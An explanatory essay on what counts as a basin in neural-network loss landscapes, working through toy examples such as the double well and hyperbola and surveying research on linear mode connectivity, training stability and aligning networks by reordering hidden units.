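# What counts as a basin in a neural network's loss landscape

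## Why the usual picture of a basin fails when minima are not isolated

Neural network researchers call a region of parameter space a basin if they treat the networks inside it as variants of one solution. A training run that enters a basin normally stays there. The term comes from dynamical systems theory, where it has an exact definition that suits a surface with a few separate minima. The minima of large networks form connected curves and surfaces instead, and the exact definition is of little practical use there.

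Researchers have therefore used "basin" in other, conflicting ways. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, use "loss basin" for a region of low loss in which the straight line between two networks also has low loss. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) places two solutions in the same basin because a curved low-loss path joins them, although the straight line between them crosses a high barrier.

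### Loss, gradient descent and minima

A network computes its output from an input and a long list of adjustable numbers, its parameters w = (w₁, …, w_N), most of which are weights on the connections between units. The loss L(w) is a single number that measures how badly the network fits its training data with those parameters. The loss landscape is the surface whose height at each point w is L(w).

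The gradient ∇L(w) lists the slope of the loss in each parameter and points uphill. Gradient descent repeats the step w → w − η∇L(w) with a small step size η. Most training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples and so adds noise. Theory is easier for gradient flow, the limit of tiny steps without noise, where the parameters follow a smooth curve given by dw/dt = −∇L(w).

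The flow stops at critical points, where the gradient is zero. A local minimum is a critical point with nothing lower nearby. At a saddle, the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. These can usually be distinguished using the Hessian, the N × N matrix of second derivatives, whose eigenvalues give the curvature in N perpendicular directions. According to the textbook chapter *Optimization and Deep Learning*, a critical point is a minimum if all the eigenvalues are positive, a maximum if all are negative, and a saddle if some are positive and some negative.

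The rule is inconclusive when some eigenvalues are zero and the rest are positive. This always happens at minima that are not isolated, meaning that every neighbourhood of the point contains other critical points. As *Fast convergence to non-isolated minima* (2023) points out, the Hessian at such a minimum cannot have only positive eigenvalues.

### Two separate wells

The basin of attraction of a minimum p is the set of all starting points from which gradient flow converges to p. For example, the one-parameter double well L(w) = (w² − 1)² has slope 4w(w² − 1), which vanishes at −1, 0 and 1. The second derivative, 12w² − 4, equals 8 at w = ±1 and −4 at w = 0, so there are two minima with loss 0 and a local maximum between them with loss 1. Gradient flow takes every positive starting point to +1 and every negative one to −1, so the basins are the positive and negative halves of the line.

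Other criteria also place the two minima in separate basins. The straight line from −1 to +1 passes over the hilltop, and in one dimension no path can go around it. For any level c below 1, the settings with loss at most c form two separate intervals, one around each minimum. With weak noise, a run stays in its own well for a very long time. Only a criterion based on what the network computes could group the two minima together. If the model's output is w²x, then +1 and −1 give the same function, but this can't be determined from the shape of the landscape.

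### A curve of minima

Now take a network with one hidden unit and no activation function, which multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂. Train it to return the input 1 unchanged, with squared error:

L(w₁, w₂) = (w₁w₂ − 1)²

The zero-loss set is the hyperbola w₁w₂ = 1, with one branch where both weights are positive and one where both are negative. The origin is a saddle where the loss is 1. At each minimum, the Hessian has eigenvalue 0 in the direction along the hyperbola and 2(w₁² + w₂²) in the perpendicular direction. *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Wendin and Altafini, 2025) works through this example with a factor of ½ in front of the loss, which changes only the speed of the flow.

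Gradient flow obeys two equations:

dw₁/dt = −2w₂(w₁w₂ − 1)

dw₂/dt = −2w₁(w₁w₂ − 1)

Multiplying the upper equation by 2w₁ and the lower by 2w₂ makes their right-hand sides identical, so subtracting gives d(w₁² − w₂²)/dt = 0. Therefore c = w₁² − w₂² keeps its starting value throughout the run. Together with w₁w₂ = 1, it determines the end point, where w₁² = ½(c + √(c² + 4)). For example, a run from (2, 0) has c = 4 and ends at about (2.058, 0.486).

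The basin of attraction of a minimum is therefore the branch of the curve w₁² − w₂² = c that passes through it. For the minimum (1, 1), it is the half-line w₁ = w₂ > 0. Each of the infinitely many minima has its own basin, and each basin has zero area, so two runs from independent random starting points would practically never start in the same one.

A basin of this kind also doesn't always return a displaced network to the minimum it started from. If a network is moved from (1, 1) to (1.1, 1), the flow carries it back to the hyperbola, but at about (1.054, 0.949). Wendin and Altafini explain that this happens in general because no minimum in a continuum of minima can be asymptotically stable, meaning that none attracts every point that starts close to it.

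The usual picture fails even for losses without hills or saddles. The loss (w₁ + w₂ − 1)² is convex, but gradient flow on it conserves w₁ − w₂, so each minimum has its own basin. *Smooth, globally Polyak–Łojasiewicz functions are nonlinear least-squares* (Boumal, Criscitiello and Rebjock, 2026) proves a general version for smooth losses whose squared gradient norm is everywhere at least a fixed multiple of the excess loss. The starting points divide into slices, each containing the points that flow to one minimum, and the slices vary smoothly from one minimum to the next. If the set of minima is more than a single point, each slice has zero volume.

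An obvious fix is to assign a basin to a whole set of minima. *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020) similarly defines an attracting locus as a set of critical points that attracts the flow from a region of positive volume, even if no single point in the set does. For the hyperbola, this gives two basins, the half-planes w₁ + w₂ > 0 and w₁ + w₂ < 0. Along the diagonal w₁ = w₂, the loss is again a double well.

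In large networks, the repaired definition can make basins too large. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, cite Nguyen's proof that all global minima belong to one connected set in networks with enough spare parameters and piecewise-linear activation functions. The repaired definition then puts every perfectly fitted network in a single basin.

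Actual training also departs from gradient flow. Gradient descent with step size η multiplies c by 1 − 4η²(w₁w₂ − 1)² at each update, so even without noise it drifts slowly from one basin to the next. Nguyen and Montúfar (2026), in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, measured this drift in a six-layer language model over 20,000 steps of SGD. Many of the quantities that gradient flow would conserve drifted less than comparable quantities without a conservation law, but in some blocks of two layers this held only for the first 5,000 steps.

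Weight decay, a common penalty on large parameters, has a stronger effect. Adding λ(w₁² + w₂²) to the hyperbola loss, with λ between 0 and 1, leaves two minima, at w₁ = w₂ = ±√(1 − λ), and makes c shrink in proportion to e^(−4λt). The textbook definition formally works again, but with λ = 0.001 the curvature is only 0.004 along the old valley, against 3.996 across it. A run therefore reaches the valley floor quickly and then spends most of its time moving along it.

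### Where degenerate minima come from

Networks have degenerate minima, where some small parameter changes leave the loss unchanged or nearly unchanged, mainly because many parameter settings produce the same outputs. In the hyperbola example, the cause is rescaling, since multiplying w₁ by any a > 0 and dividing w₂ by a leaves the output the same. The incoming and outgoing weights of the widely used ReLU unit, which passes on positive inputs and replaces negative ones with zero, can be rescaled in the same way. Each such unit adds a direction in which the loss is flat.

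A network without activation functions has even more freedom to change its weights without changing its output, because any invertible matrix can be inserted between two layers along with its inverse. Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* that the zero-loss set of a linear network with l layers of equal width has 2^(l−1) connected pieces when the data has full rank, whatever the width. The hyperbola is the case l = 2, so it has two pieces.

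Reordering hidden units also leaves the function unchanged, provided each unit keeps its connections. A layer of d units has d! orderings, or 3,628,800 for ten units. By itself, this symmetry creates separate copies of a solution rather than a continuous valley.

Spare parameters, by contrast, can let the function change on inputs outside the training set while the training loss stays at zero. Fitting n examples with single-number outputs exactly imposes n equations on N parameters, and if the equations are independent, the solutions form a surface of dimension N − n. Suppose a model outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and its only training example pairs the input (1, 1) with the output 1. Its loss is the convex trough above. The weight settings (w₁, w₂) = (1, 0) and (0, 1) are joined by a path of zero training loss along the trough's floor, but for the unseen input (1, 0), the model returns 1 at the first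 setting and 0 at the second.

Measurements fit this account. Huang and Deng report that the Hessians of trained networks typically have a few large eigenvalues and many close to zero.

The minima on the hyperbola form a smooth curve, and the loss curves upward in every direction across it. This is called the Morse–Bott property, and much of the theory of non-isolated minima assumes it, but not every valley of minima has it. If we train the same two-weight network to output 0 instead of 1, the loss becomes (w₁w₂)². The zero-loss set is then the two coordinate axes, and the property fails at the origin, where they cross.

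The crossing is a singular point where the entire Hessian vanishes. At distance a from it along an axis, the band of settings with loss below ε has half-width √ε/a, so the valley widens towards the crossing. The flow also slows down there. A run along the diagonal w₁ = w₂ approaches the origin only like 1/(2√t), while runs that end elsewhere on the axes converge exponentially fast. The local learning coefficient, from singular learning theory, measures such differences in volume.

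### Early commitment and late change

The claim that training settles on a basin early rests mainly on experiments in which researchers train a network for a while, duplicate it, continue training both copies with different random batches, and compare the results. Kwok and colleagues write that Frankle and others found an early unstable period, and that copies made after it end with no substantial barrier on the straight line between them. *Model Merging* (2026) describes the end of this period as the moment when the run commits to a linearly connected minimum.

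Kwok and colleagues then removed the noise by giving both copies identical batches, and disturbed one copy once. At the start of training, changing a single weight was enough to separate the results, but later it was not. Larger disturbances could still separate networks after ordinary training noise no longer did. Whether a network is committed to a region therefore depends on the size of the disturbance. Work by Yunis and colleagues, included in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), found no obvious transition in simple measures of convexity when runs become committed to the same region.

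Some networks nevertheless change markedly long after this period. In grokking, a network fits its training data while still performing at chance level on unseen examples, and generalizes only much later. Power, Burda and colleagues observed this on small algorithmic datasets (*Grokking*, 2022). When the network generalizes, its error on unseen examples drops sharply while its training error stays close to zero (*Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation*, 2026).

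A large change in behaviour need not require a new basin, so a network can commit to a basin early in training and still change its behaviour late. In the model with one training example, predictions change as the parameters move along a connected set of minima with zero loss. Whether this movement leaves the basin depends on the definition. Under the textbook definition, every point along the way is in a new basin, while under a definition based on connected sets of minima, the whole path stays in one basin.

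### Four tests for a definition

A usable definition should sort networks into non-overlapping classes, so if networks A and B share a basin, and B and C share a basin, then A and C must share one too. A rule such as "less than one unit apart" fails this test, but dividing a set into its connected pieces always passes. The textbook definition also passes, because a gradient-flow path has at most one end point.

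The textbook definition also sorts points into classes that change with the coordinates. If we replace w₁ by 2u in the hyperbola loss and run gradient flow in u and w₂, the run from w₁ = 2, w₂ = 0 ends at about (w₁, w₂) = (2.197, 0.455) instead of (2.058, 0.486). This counts against a definition meant to describe the fitted functions. It matters less for one meant to predict where training goes, because SGD responds to curvature in the coordinates actually used, as *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab, 2025) observes.

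Many definitions also depend on a threshold. In the double well, the settings with loss at most 0.9 form two regions and those with loss at most 1.1 form one, so the number of basins depends on the threshold the researcher picks. The textbook definition has the advantage of not needing one.

The textbook definition is also hard to apply to a network with millions of parameters. Gradient flow cannot be computed to its exact limit at that size, and SGD does not follow it. Even a good approximation would not help much, because two separately trained networks almost never end at exactly the same parameters, so nearly every pair would count as being in different basins.

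## Basins as sets joined by straight lines

To avoid these difficulties, researchers often ignore gradient flow and look at the straight line between two trained networks. If the networks have parameters A and B, every point (1 − t)A + tB with t between 0 and 1 is itself a network, whose weights are weighted averages of the corresponding weights in A and B. The loss barrier is the furthest that the loss on this segment rises above the same weighted average of the two end losses:

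barrier(A, B) = max over t of [L((1 − t)A + tB) − (1 − t)L(A) − tL(B)]

Under this rule, networks A and B share a basin if they are linearly connected, meaning that the barrier between them is below a chosen tolerance. In the double well, the barrier between −1 and +1 is 1, so they are in separate basins for any tolerance up to 1.

Some papers subtract the plain mean of the two end values instead, including *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) and *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026). This makes no difference if A and B have equal losses. But on a steady slope from loss 1 down to loss 0, the weighted average gives no barrier, while the plain mean gives a barrier of 0.5. The choice therefore matters when comparing checkpoints (saved states of a single run) from before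 and after a fall in the loss.

On the line segment between two networks, a convex loss never rises above the weighted average of the losses at the endpoints, so a positive barrier proves that the loss is not convex on any region containing the whole segment. The absence of a barrier does not prove that the loss is convex. Kwok and colleagues treat networks with no barrier between them as belonging to one convex basin, but they note that this requires extra assumptions.

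### Copying a network partway through training

Frankle and colleagues credit Nagarajan and Kolter with the earliest example of linear connectivity, from 2019. Nagarajan and Kolter started small networks from the same random weights, trained them on separate halves of a set of handwritten digits, and found constant test error along the line between them. Frankle and colleagues then asked how early in training this kind of outcome is settled in larger image classifiers. Their experiment has four steps:

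1. Train a network for k steps.
2. Copy it, and train both copies to the end with different random data orders and different random alterations of the images.
3. Measure the error, meaning the share of images classified wrongly, at 30 evenly spaced points on the line between the two results.
4. Subtract the mean error of the two results from the highest error on the line.

They called the network stable at step k if the answer was below 2 percentage points, averaged over nine combinations of starting weights and data orders. With k = 0, only the smallest network passed. For all the others, the error on the line rose to the level of random guessing, even though both copies had started from identical weights. Copies made somewhat later did pass:

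| Network | Dataset | Stable from | Share of training completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | start | 0% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | step 1,000 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | step 2,000 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | epoch 28 | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | epoch 18 | 20% |

An epoch is one pass through the training data. The figures for the two ImageNet networks are for test error. On training error, which is closer to the loss landscape, ResNet-50 became stable later and Inception-v3 did not become stable at any step tested.

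Copies made later also have less time to drift apart, which alone could explain the result. Frankle and colleagues checked this on the two CIFAR-10 networks by training every pair of copies for a full-length run with the learning-rate schedule restarted, and the results were indistinguishable. Yunis and colleagues, in work included in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, found that the distance between two copies after training is about the same order of magnitude as their distance from the point where they split, so the copies are not simply too close together for a barrier to fit between them. Di Carlo and colleagues reproduced the fall in the barrier with a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100.

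In these experiments, the noise continues from step k to the end of training, so they can't show how much disturbance it takes to separate two copies at a given moment. Kwok and colleagues tested this by applying single disturbances at different times. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, disturbances applied just 0.5% of the way through training produced much smaller barriers than the same disturbances at the start. After the halfway point, only very large disturbances, about 10% of the scale of the initial weights, left any barrier. The 3% that Frankle and colleagues reported for this type of network is therefore best read as the point in training when it can withstand ordinary training noise.

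More training doesn't always make a network more stable. Kwok and colleagues also took checkpoints of the language model MultiBERT after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pre-training and fine-tuned them (trained them further on a narrower task). On two language-understanding tasks, the last checkpoint gave the largest barriers.

A network can also be stable before it reaches its final region. Yunis and colleagues cite earlier findings that the training loss can rise sharply on the line between an early checkpoint and the final one from the same run. The sibling experiment measures whether the copies will end up together. To find out whether a late transition took a network into a new basin, we would instead have to interpolate between checkpoints from before and after the transition.

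### From pairs of networks to convex regions

A basin ought to be a region, and linear connectivity is only a relation between two points. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, complained that researchers use the word "basin" loosely, and proposed a formal definition. It starts from a closed convex set S, which contains the whole segment between any two of its points. Let μ be the average loss over S. Then S is an (ε, δ)-basin if it meets three conditions:

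- The loss at a random point of S differs from μ by at most ε on average.
- Draw two random points of S, follow the line from one through the other to the edge of S, and add random noise of typical length δ in all directions. The average loss there is at least μ + 2ε.
- Continue past the edge along the same line instead, by a random distance of scale δ. The average loss is again at least μ + 2ε.

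In other words, the loss must be nearly level inside the basin and rise outside it. Neyshabur and colleagues tested this on image classifiers pre-trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on other images, using test error as the loss. Two networks fine-tuned on photographs lay about 193 units apart in an (ε, δ)-basin with ε = 0.0038, δ = 49.14 and an average error of 0.2111. Pairs trained from random weights did not share a basin for any reasonable ε. The researchers found the basin's edge by extending the line between the two networks until it left the basin. Their measurements therefore support the claim that the loss is level along part of that line and rises at both ends more directly than the claim that it is level in all dimensions.

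The requirement of rising edges suits a bowl better than a valley. On the convex trough (w₁ + w₂ − 1)², a segment of the valley floor has zero loss throughout and meets the condition on noise if δ is large enough. But the loss stays at zero along the floor past the end of the segment, so the segment is not a basin for any positive ε. The definition also allows many basins where we would expect one. For L(w) = w² and δ² ≥ 2ε, every sufficiently short interval centred on 0 is an (ε, δ)-basin.

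*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) drops the condition on the edges and defines an ε-convex basin as a convex set on which the loss is convex up to a slack of ε. The paper notes that good connections between all pairs of networks are necessary for such a basin but not sufficient. For example, the loss (27xy(1 − x − y))² is zero along all three sides of the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), so every pair of corners has zero barrier, but the loss at the centre is 1.

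Sibling networks seem to avoid this problem. Yunis and colleagues made many copies of one network, trained them separately, and evaluated random weighted averages of them. When the copies were made late enough in training, these averages almost always had a lower training loss than the networks being averaged, whereas random perturbations of the individual networks almost always raised the loss. The region also extended in as many directions as the number of copies allowed, even with more than 300 copies of a LeNet. This is good evidence for a broad region of low loss between siblings, although random sampling could still miss a small area of higher loss inside it.

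### Sharing a basin with one network but not with its neighbour

The rule based on barriers does not sort networks into separate classes, even on the hyperbola. Take two minima (a, 1/a) and (b, 1/b) of L = (w₁w₂ − 1)² and multiply the two interpolated weights. Their product is 1 + t(1 − t)(a − b)²/ab, so the loss on the segment is [t(1 − t)(a − b)²/ab]². It is highest halfway along, which gives

barrier = ((a − b)²/4ab)²

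The barrier from (1, 1) to either (2, 0.5) or (0.5, 2) is 1/64, or about 0.016. The barrier between (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) is about 0.32. With a tolerance of 0.05, the relation is therefore not transitive, because (1, 1) shares a basin with each of the other two minima, but those two do not share a basin with each other.

A stricter tolerance doesn't solve the problem. If we require a barrier of exactly zero, each minimum on the hyperbola is alone in its basin, as under the textbook definition. Transitivity still fails where two valleys cross. For the loss (w₁w₂)², the straight segments from (1, 0) and (0, 1) to the origin have zero loss, but on the segment between the two points the loss rises to 1/16.

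We could make the relation transitive by putting two networks in the same basin whenever a chain of linearly connected networks joins them. On the hyperbola, this makes the whole positive branch one basin. The barrier between (1, 1) and (1000, 0.001) is more than 62,000, but eight equal multiplicative steps along the curve join them, each with a barrier below 0.05. The chain follows a bent path of low loss, so two networks in the same basin no longer need a straight line of low loss between them.

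Barrier height is also a poor guide to whether two minima belong to separate valleys. The segment from (1, 1) to (−1, −1) crosses between the two branches of the hyperbola and has a barrier of 1, while the segment from (2.5, 0.4) to (0.4, 2.5) joins two points on the same branch and has a higher barrier, about 1.22.

Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, note that the common phrase "linearly connected mode" makes sense only if linear connectivity is transitive. Measurements on real networks suggest that it often isn't. Sonthalia, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2024), in *Do Deep Neural Network Solutions Form a Star Domain?*, trained what they call a star model by lowering the loss at random points on the lines from it to 50 separately trained networks. They then measured the barriers between the star model and five held-out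 networks, after reordering hidden units to align the networks.

For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Sonthalia and colleagues measured an average barrier of 0.078 between the star model and a held-out network, and 0.383 between two ordinary networks. With a tolerance of 0.1, a typical ordinary network shares a basin with the star model but not with another ordinary network. The star model reduced the barrier by a smaller proportion on harder tasks. On ImageNet, the barriers were 2.794 with the star model and 5.948 without it, both far too high for the networks to count as linearly connected.

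### What counts as straight depends on the coordinates

The positive branch of the hyperbola has a barrier because the valley is curved, and a change of coordinates can straighten the valley. If u = ln w₁ and v = ln w₂, the loss becomes (e^(u+v) − 1)², and the minima lie on the straight line u + v = 0, with no barrier between them. The halfway point between (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) is now (1, 1) instead of (1.25, 1.25).

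All the minima on the hyperbola compute the same function, so the barrier in the original coordinates does not indicate a difference in behaviour. Interpolating between a large network and a rescaled copy of it can also give a worse result than either.

Replacing w₁ by 2u moved the textbook basins of the hyperbola, but it does not change any barrier, because a straight line in one set of coordinates is still straight in the other. Only a change of coordinates that bends straight lines, such as taking logarithms, can create or remove a barrier.

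Two large networks can also be joined by a curved path of low loss when the straight line between them crosses a high barrier. In *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained versions of the language model GPT-2 with two optimizers, AdamW and Muon. They found a substantial barrier on the straight line between the resulting models, but also a curved path of low loss.

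### Ridges on a mountainside

*Landscaping Linear Mode Connectivity* (Singh, Adilova and colleagues, 2024) uses an analogy to explain why copies made later in training should have lower barriers. It compares training to walking down a mountainside with ridges at various heights. Two walkers who separate near the summit can descend on opposite sides of a high ridge. If they separate further down, the slope carries both the same way, and only lower ridges can come between them.

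To test the picture, they copied a ResNet-20 at several points in training and plotted the error between the copies throughout the rest of the run. A wide ridge separated copies made at the start throughout training. Copies made after a few epochs descended together at first, but within 10 to 20 more epochs, long before the runs finished, a lower ridge appeared between them and remained to the end. Copies made much later had only a bump between them. Copies made earlier also ended at wider angles to each other and settled sooner on the direction that separated them, which fits the picture.

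Singh and colleagues also derived an estimate of the barrier from the distance and curvature between two minima. Let d = B − A, and let H_A and H_B be the Hessians at the two ends. Halfway along the segment, the estimate is

barrier ≈ ⅛ dᵀ · ½(H_A + H_B) · d

The loss barrier on the straight line between two minima can be estimated by expanding the loss around each minimum to second order and averaging the two expansions. By this estimate, the barrier should be high if the minima are far apart in directions of strong curvature, and low if they differ mainly in flat directions. In a reported test on a ResNet-20, the predictions were roughly the right size, although the networks were far enough apart for the higher-order terms left out of the estimate to matter.

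The estimate does worse on the small examples. In the double well, d = 2 and both second derivatives are 8, so it predicts a barrier of 4, but the true barrier is 1. On the hyperbola, the estimate is also exactly four times the true barrier for every pair of minima, however close together. In both cases, the loss along the segment is proportional to t²(1 − t)², and the estimate for such a curve is always four times its height. For neighbouring minima in a curved valley, the second-order term is so small that the neglected terms are just as important. The formula can help explain why distance and curvature matter, but it should not replace measuring the barrier directly.

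### How researchers apply the test, and what it is good for

Papers differ in how much of a rise in loss or error they tolerate along the segment and in how many points they evaluate. Frankle and colleagues allowed error to rise by 2 percentage points. Sharma and colleagues write that researchers typically set the tolerance at the expected sampling noise in the measured loss. They evaluated 25 points on each segment, while *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* uses steps of 0.1 for its vision models.

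In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) fine-tuned a language model with four billion parameters in two ways: with evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights and favour those that score well, and with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that uses gradients. They then measured accuracy at only five points on the straight line between the two resulting models, at t = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, where 0 and 1 are the models themselves. Accuracy did not drop significantly in between, so they concluded that the two models were in the same loss basin throughout a sequence of four tasks.

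That is a strong conclusion to draw from three interior points. Barriers usually peak near the middle of the segment, so the test would probably have detected a broad hump, but it could have missed a narrow ridge between the measured points. After the first task, evolution strategies had moved the model about 87 units from its starting weights and GRPO had moved it 1 unit, in nearly perpendicular directions. The gaps between the measured points were therefore more than 20 units wide, over 20 times the length of the GRPO update. Accuracy can also stay level while the loss rises, because it measures only whether answers are right. The results of Hoy and colleagues are good evidence that mixtures of these two models work well, but weaker evidence about the shape of the loss between them.

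For many purposes, it is enough to know that the loss stays low along the straight line between two networks. Testing this requires no further training or search for a path, only evaluating the loss at a few dozen points. The test is also directly relevant to weight averaging, which combines several networks into one by averaging their parameters. As *Task Vector Descent* (2026) explains, a simple average of two networks is a point on the line between them. If the barrier is low, the average performs about as well as the originals, and sometimes better. Neyshabur and colleagues found points between their fine-tuned networks that slightly outperformed both networks. An average of three or more networks lies off the lines between pairs, so it needs a separate check.

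Stability in the sibling experiment also predicts whether pruning will work. Frankle and colleagues trained networks, removed the smallest weights, reset the rest to their values from an early training step and trained again. The sparsest pruned networks matched the full network's accuracy only if they were stable to training noise.

The dependence on coordinates is not a problem when deciding whether to average the weights. Averaging (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) gives (1.25, 1.25), which returns about 1.56 for an input of 1, while both original networks return 1. The barrier of 0.32 is the averaged network's squared error.

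## Basins after reordering hidden units

Two networks can compute exactly the same function and still have a high barrier between them, simply because their hidden units are in a different order. A network with two ReLU units is enough to show this:

f(x) = a₁·ReLU(u₁x) + a₂·ReLU(u₂x)

Suppose we train a network with two hidden ReLU units to return |x| on the inputs 1 and −1. Setting A has incoming weights (u₁, u₂) = (1, −1), setting B has (−1, 1), and all outgoing weights are 1. Both settings fit the data exactly. In A, unit 1 is active for positive inputs and unit 2 for negative ones, while in B the roles are swapped.

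At a fraction t of the way along the segment from A to B, the network outputs |1 − 2t|·|x|. Halfway along, both incoming weights are 0, so the network outputs 0 for every input and the mean squared error is 1, which is the height of the barrier. A curved path can lower this peak but not remove it. Swapping B's two hidden units makes B identical to A, which leaves no barrier.

The aligned barrier is the smallest barrier over all such reorderings:

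aligned barrier(A, B) = min over π of barrier(A, π(B))

Here π reorders the units within each hidden layer of B, and each unit keeps its connections. Under this definition, two networks share a basin if their aligned barrier is below a chosen tolerance.

Alignment does not remove barriers that come from other symmetries. The hyperbola network has only one hidden unit, so there is nothing to reorder, and the barrier between (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) is still 0.32.

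### The conjecture of a single basin

In *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks* (2021), Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues conjectured that networks trained with SGD will probably have no barrier between them once their hidden units are suitably reordered. In their informal version, most SGD solutions belong to a set whose members can all be reordered so that no barrier remains between any two. The formal version applies only to networks above some unspecified width. Entezari and colleagues left out rescaling because SGD tends to balance the weights and so favours a particular scale, whereas it is equally likely to produce any order of the units.

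"The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks" proves a limited result for two networks, each with one hidden layer of h ReLU units and random, untrained weights. For a given input, some reordering of one network's hidden units brings the interpolated network's output close to the weighted average of the two original outputs. With d input numbers, the bound on the error shrinks roughly as h^(−1/(2d+4)), which is very slow for large d. Halving the bound takes 64 times as many units if d = 1, and 2^1572 times as many for a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit.

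Entezari and colleagues could check every reordering of trained networks only up to 16 units in a single layer, which already have about 2 × 10^13 orderings. They therefore compared separately trained networks with randomly reordered copies of one network, for which the conjecture is true by construction. Across more than 3,000 trained networks, the two groups had similar barriers. This supports the conjecture only weakly because, as Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa point out in *Git Re-Basin* (2022), separately trained networks could have barriers of this size even if no reordering removed them.

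### How matching algorithms look for an alignment

Ainsworth and colleagues looked for the reorderings themselves. A network with three hidden layers of 512 units has more than 10^3498 of them, so they proposed three methods that avoid an exhaustive search:

- Activation matching runs the training data through both networks and records each unit's outputs. In each layer, it pairs the units of A and B so that the total squared difference between their outputs is as small as possible. This is a linear assignment problem, which standard algorithms solve exactly and quickly.
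- Weight matching uses no data. It tries to minimize the distance between the parameters of A and the reordered B. Reordering a layer affects the weights on both sides of it, so the layers cannot be solved separately, and with two or more hidden layers the problem is NP-hard (no known algorithm solves every case efficiently). The method solves the assignment problem for one layer while holding the others fixed, moves on to another layer, and repeats this until nothing improves.
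- Straight-through matching uses gradients to search for the reordering with the lowest loss halfway between the networks. It gave the best results but needed far more computation.

In the |x| example, the squared distance between A and B is 8 in the original order and 0 after the swap, so weight matching chooses the swap. Activation matching does too, because unit 1 of A and unit 2 of B both output 1 for the input 1 and 0 for the input −1.

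All three methods removed the barrier between fully connected networks trained on MNIST. Using weight matching, Ainsworth and colleagues were also the first to remove the barrier between independently trained ResNets on CIFAR-10, but they needed ResNet-20s with 32 times the standard width. For standard ResNet-50s on ImageNet, alignment lowered the barrier by 67%.

Normalization also mattered. In their CIFAR-10 networks, Ainsworth and colleagues replaced batch normalization with layer normalization, which rescales each example's activations across the units of a layer and works the same whatever order the units are in. Batch normalization relies on a stored mean and variance for each unit, and these are wrong for an interpolated network. For ImageNet, they kept batch normalization and recalculated these values after interpolating.

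### Alignment early in training

Ainsworth and colleagues could not find a reordering that connected two networks early in training, and concluded that this connectivity emerges gradually. Sharma and colleagues showed that the failure was due at least partly to the search method. They trained two VGG-16 networks from different random weights, found a reordering at the end of training and applied it to earlier pairs of checkpoints. The error barrier was then only 3 to 8 percentage points throughout training, compared with about 70 points between the finished networks without reordering.

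Weight matching on the checkpoints themselves failed until about epoch 80, even though a good reordering existed. Sharma and colleagues found that the method depends on large weights, which develop late in training. Removing the smallest weights did not affect the matching, but removing random weights made it worse.

A low error barrier is weak evidence that the earliest checkpoints are aligned, because a network still close to random guessing has little accuracy to lose, whatever the order of its units.

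### When reordering is not enough

Even when two networks are well aligned, their average can perform poorly. *REPAIR* (Jordan et al., 2022) traces this to variance collapse, in which the activations of an interpolated network vary too little across inputs. In the first hidden layer, the signal entering a unit of the halfway network is the average of the signals entering the two original units. If those signals each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.5, the average has variance 0.75, and later layers can shrink it further. In the unaligned |x| network, the signals x and −x average to zero.

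Jordan and colleagues counter the collapse by rescaling the signals that enter the units. In *BUMP*, Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) credit them with extending Ainsworth and colleagues' results to networks with batch normalization and networks with no normalization. But rescaling a unit's input has the same effect as changing its weights, so the rescaled network generally no longer lies on the line between the two original networks. Its low loss is good evidence that the originals can be combined, but does not show that the loss is low along that line.

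Some architectures also have symmetries beyond reordering. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, use attention layers, which multiply pairs of weight matrices together. As in a linear network, we can insert an invertible matrix and its inverse between the two without changing the output. According to Kiss and colleagues, Theus and colleagues (2025) considered a wider class of symmetries that includes reordering and were the first to demonstrate linear connectivity for transformers.

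Tran, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures*, studied networks that combine several subnetworks, called experts, using a gate that sets how much each one contributes. Reordering the experts together with their gate weights leaves the output unchanged, and so does adding the same amount to every gate score. They found that reordering alone was enough to produce linear connectivity in these networks.

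Allowing more symmetries can lower the aligned barrier but never raise it, because the minimum is then taken over more candidates. If we allowed rescaling on the hyperbola, we could turn (0.5, 2) into (2, 0.5), and the barrier of 0.32 would disappear. Researchers who claim that two networks share a basin after alignment should therefore state which symmetries they allowed.

In linear networks, reordering hidden units can also move a minimum from one disconnected piece of the zero-loss set to another. Zhao and colleagues prove that if every hidden layer has at least two units, then for any two minima, some reordering of one network's units puts both in the same connected piece. A zero-loss path then connects them, though it may not be straight.

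### When width makes reordering unnecessary

Averaging the weights of very wide networks may work well even without aligning their hidden units. To see why, suppose the |x| network has four hidden units. One setting uses units 1 and 2 as before and has zero weights elsewhere, and another uses units 3 and 4 in the same way. The network halfway between them outputs ½|x|, which is exactly |x| when doubled. Its loss is 0.25, compared with 1 in the two-unit example.

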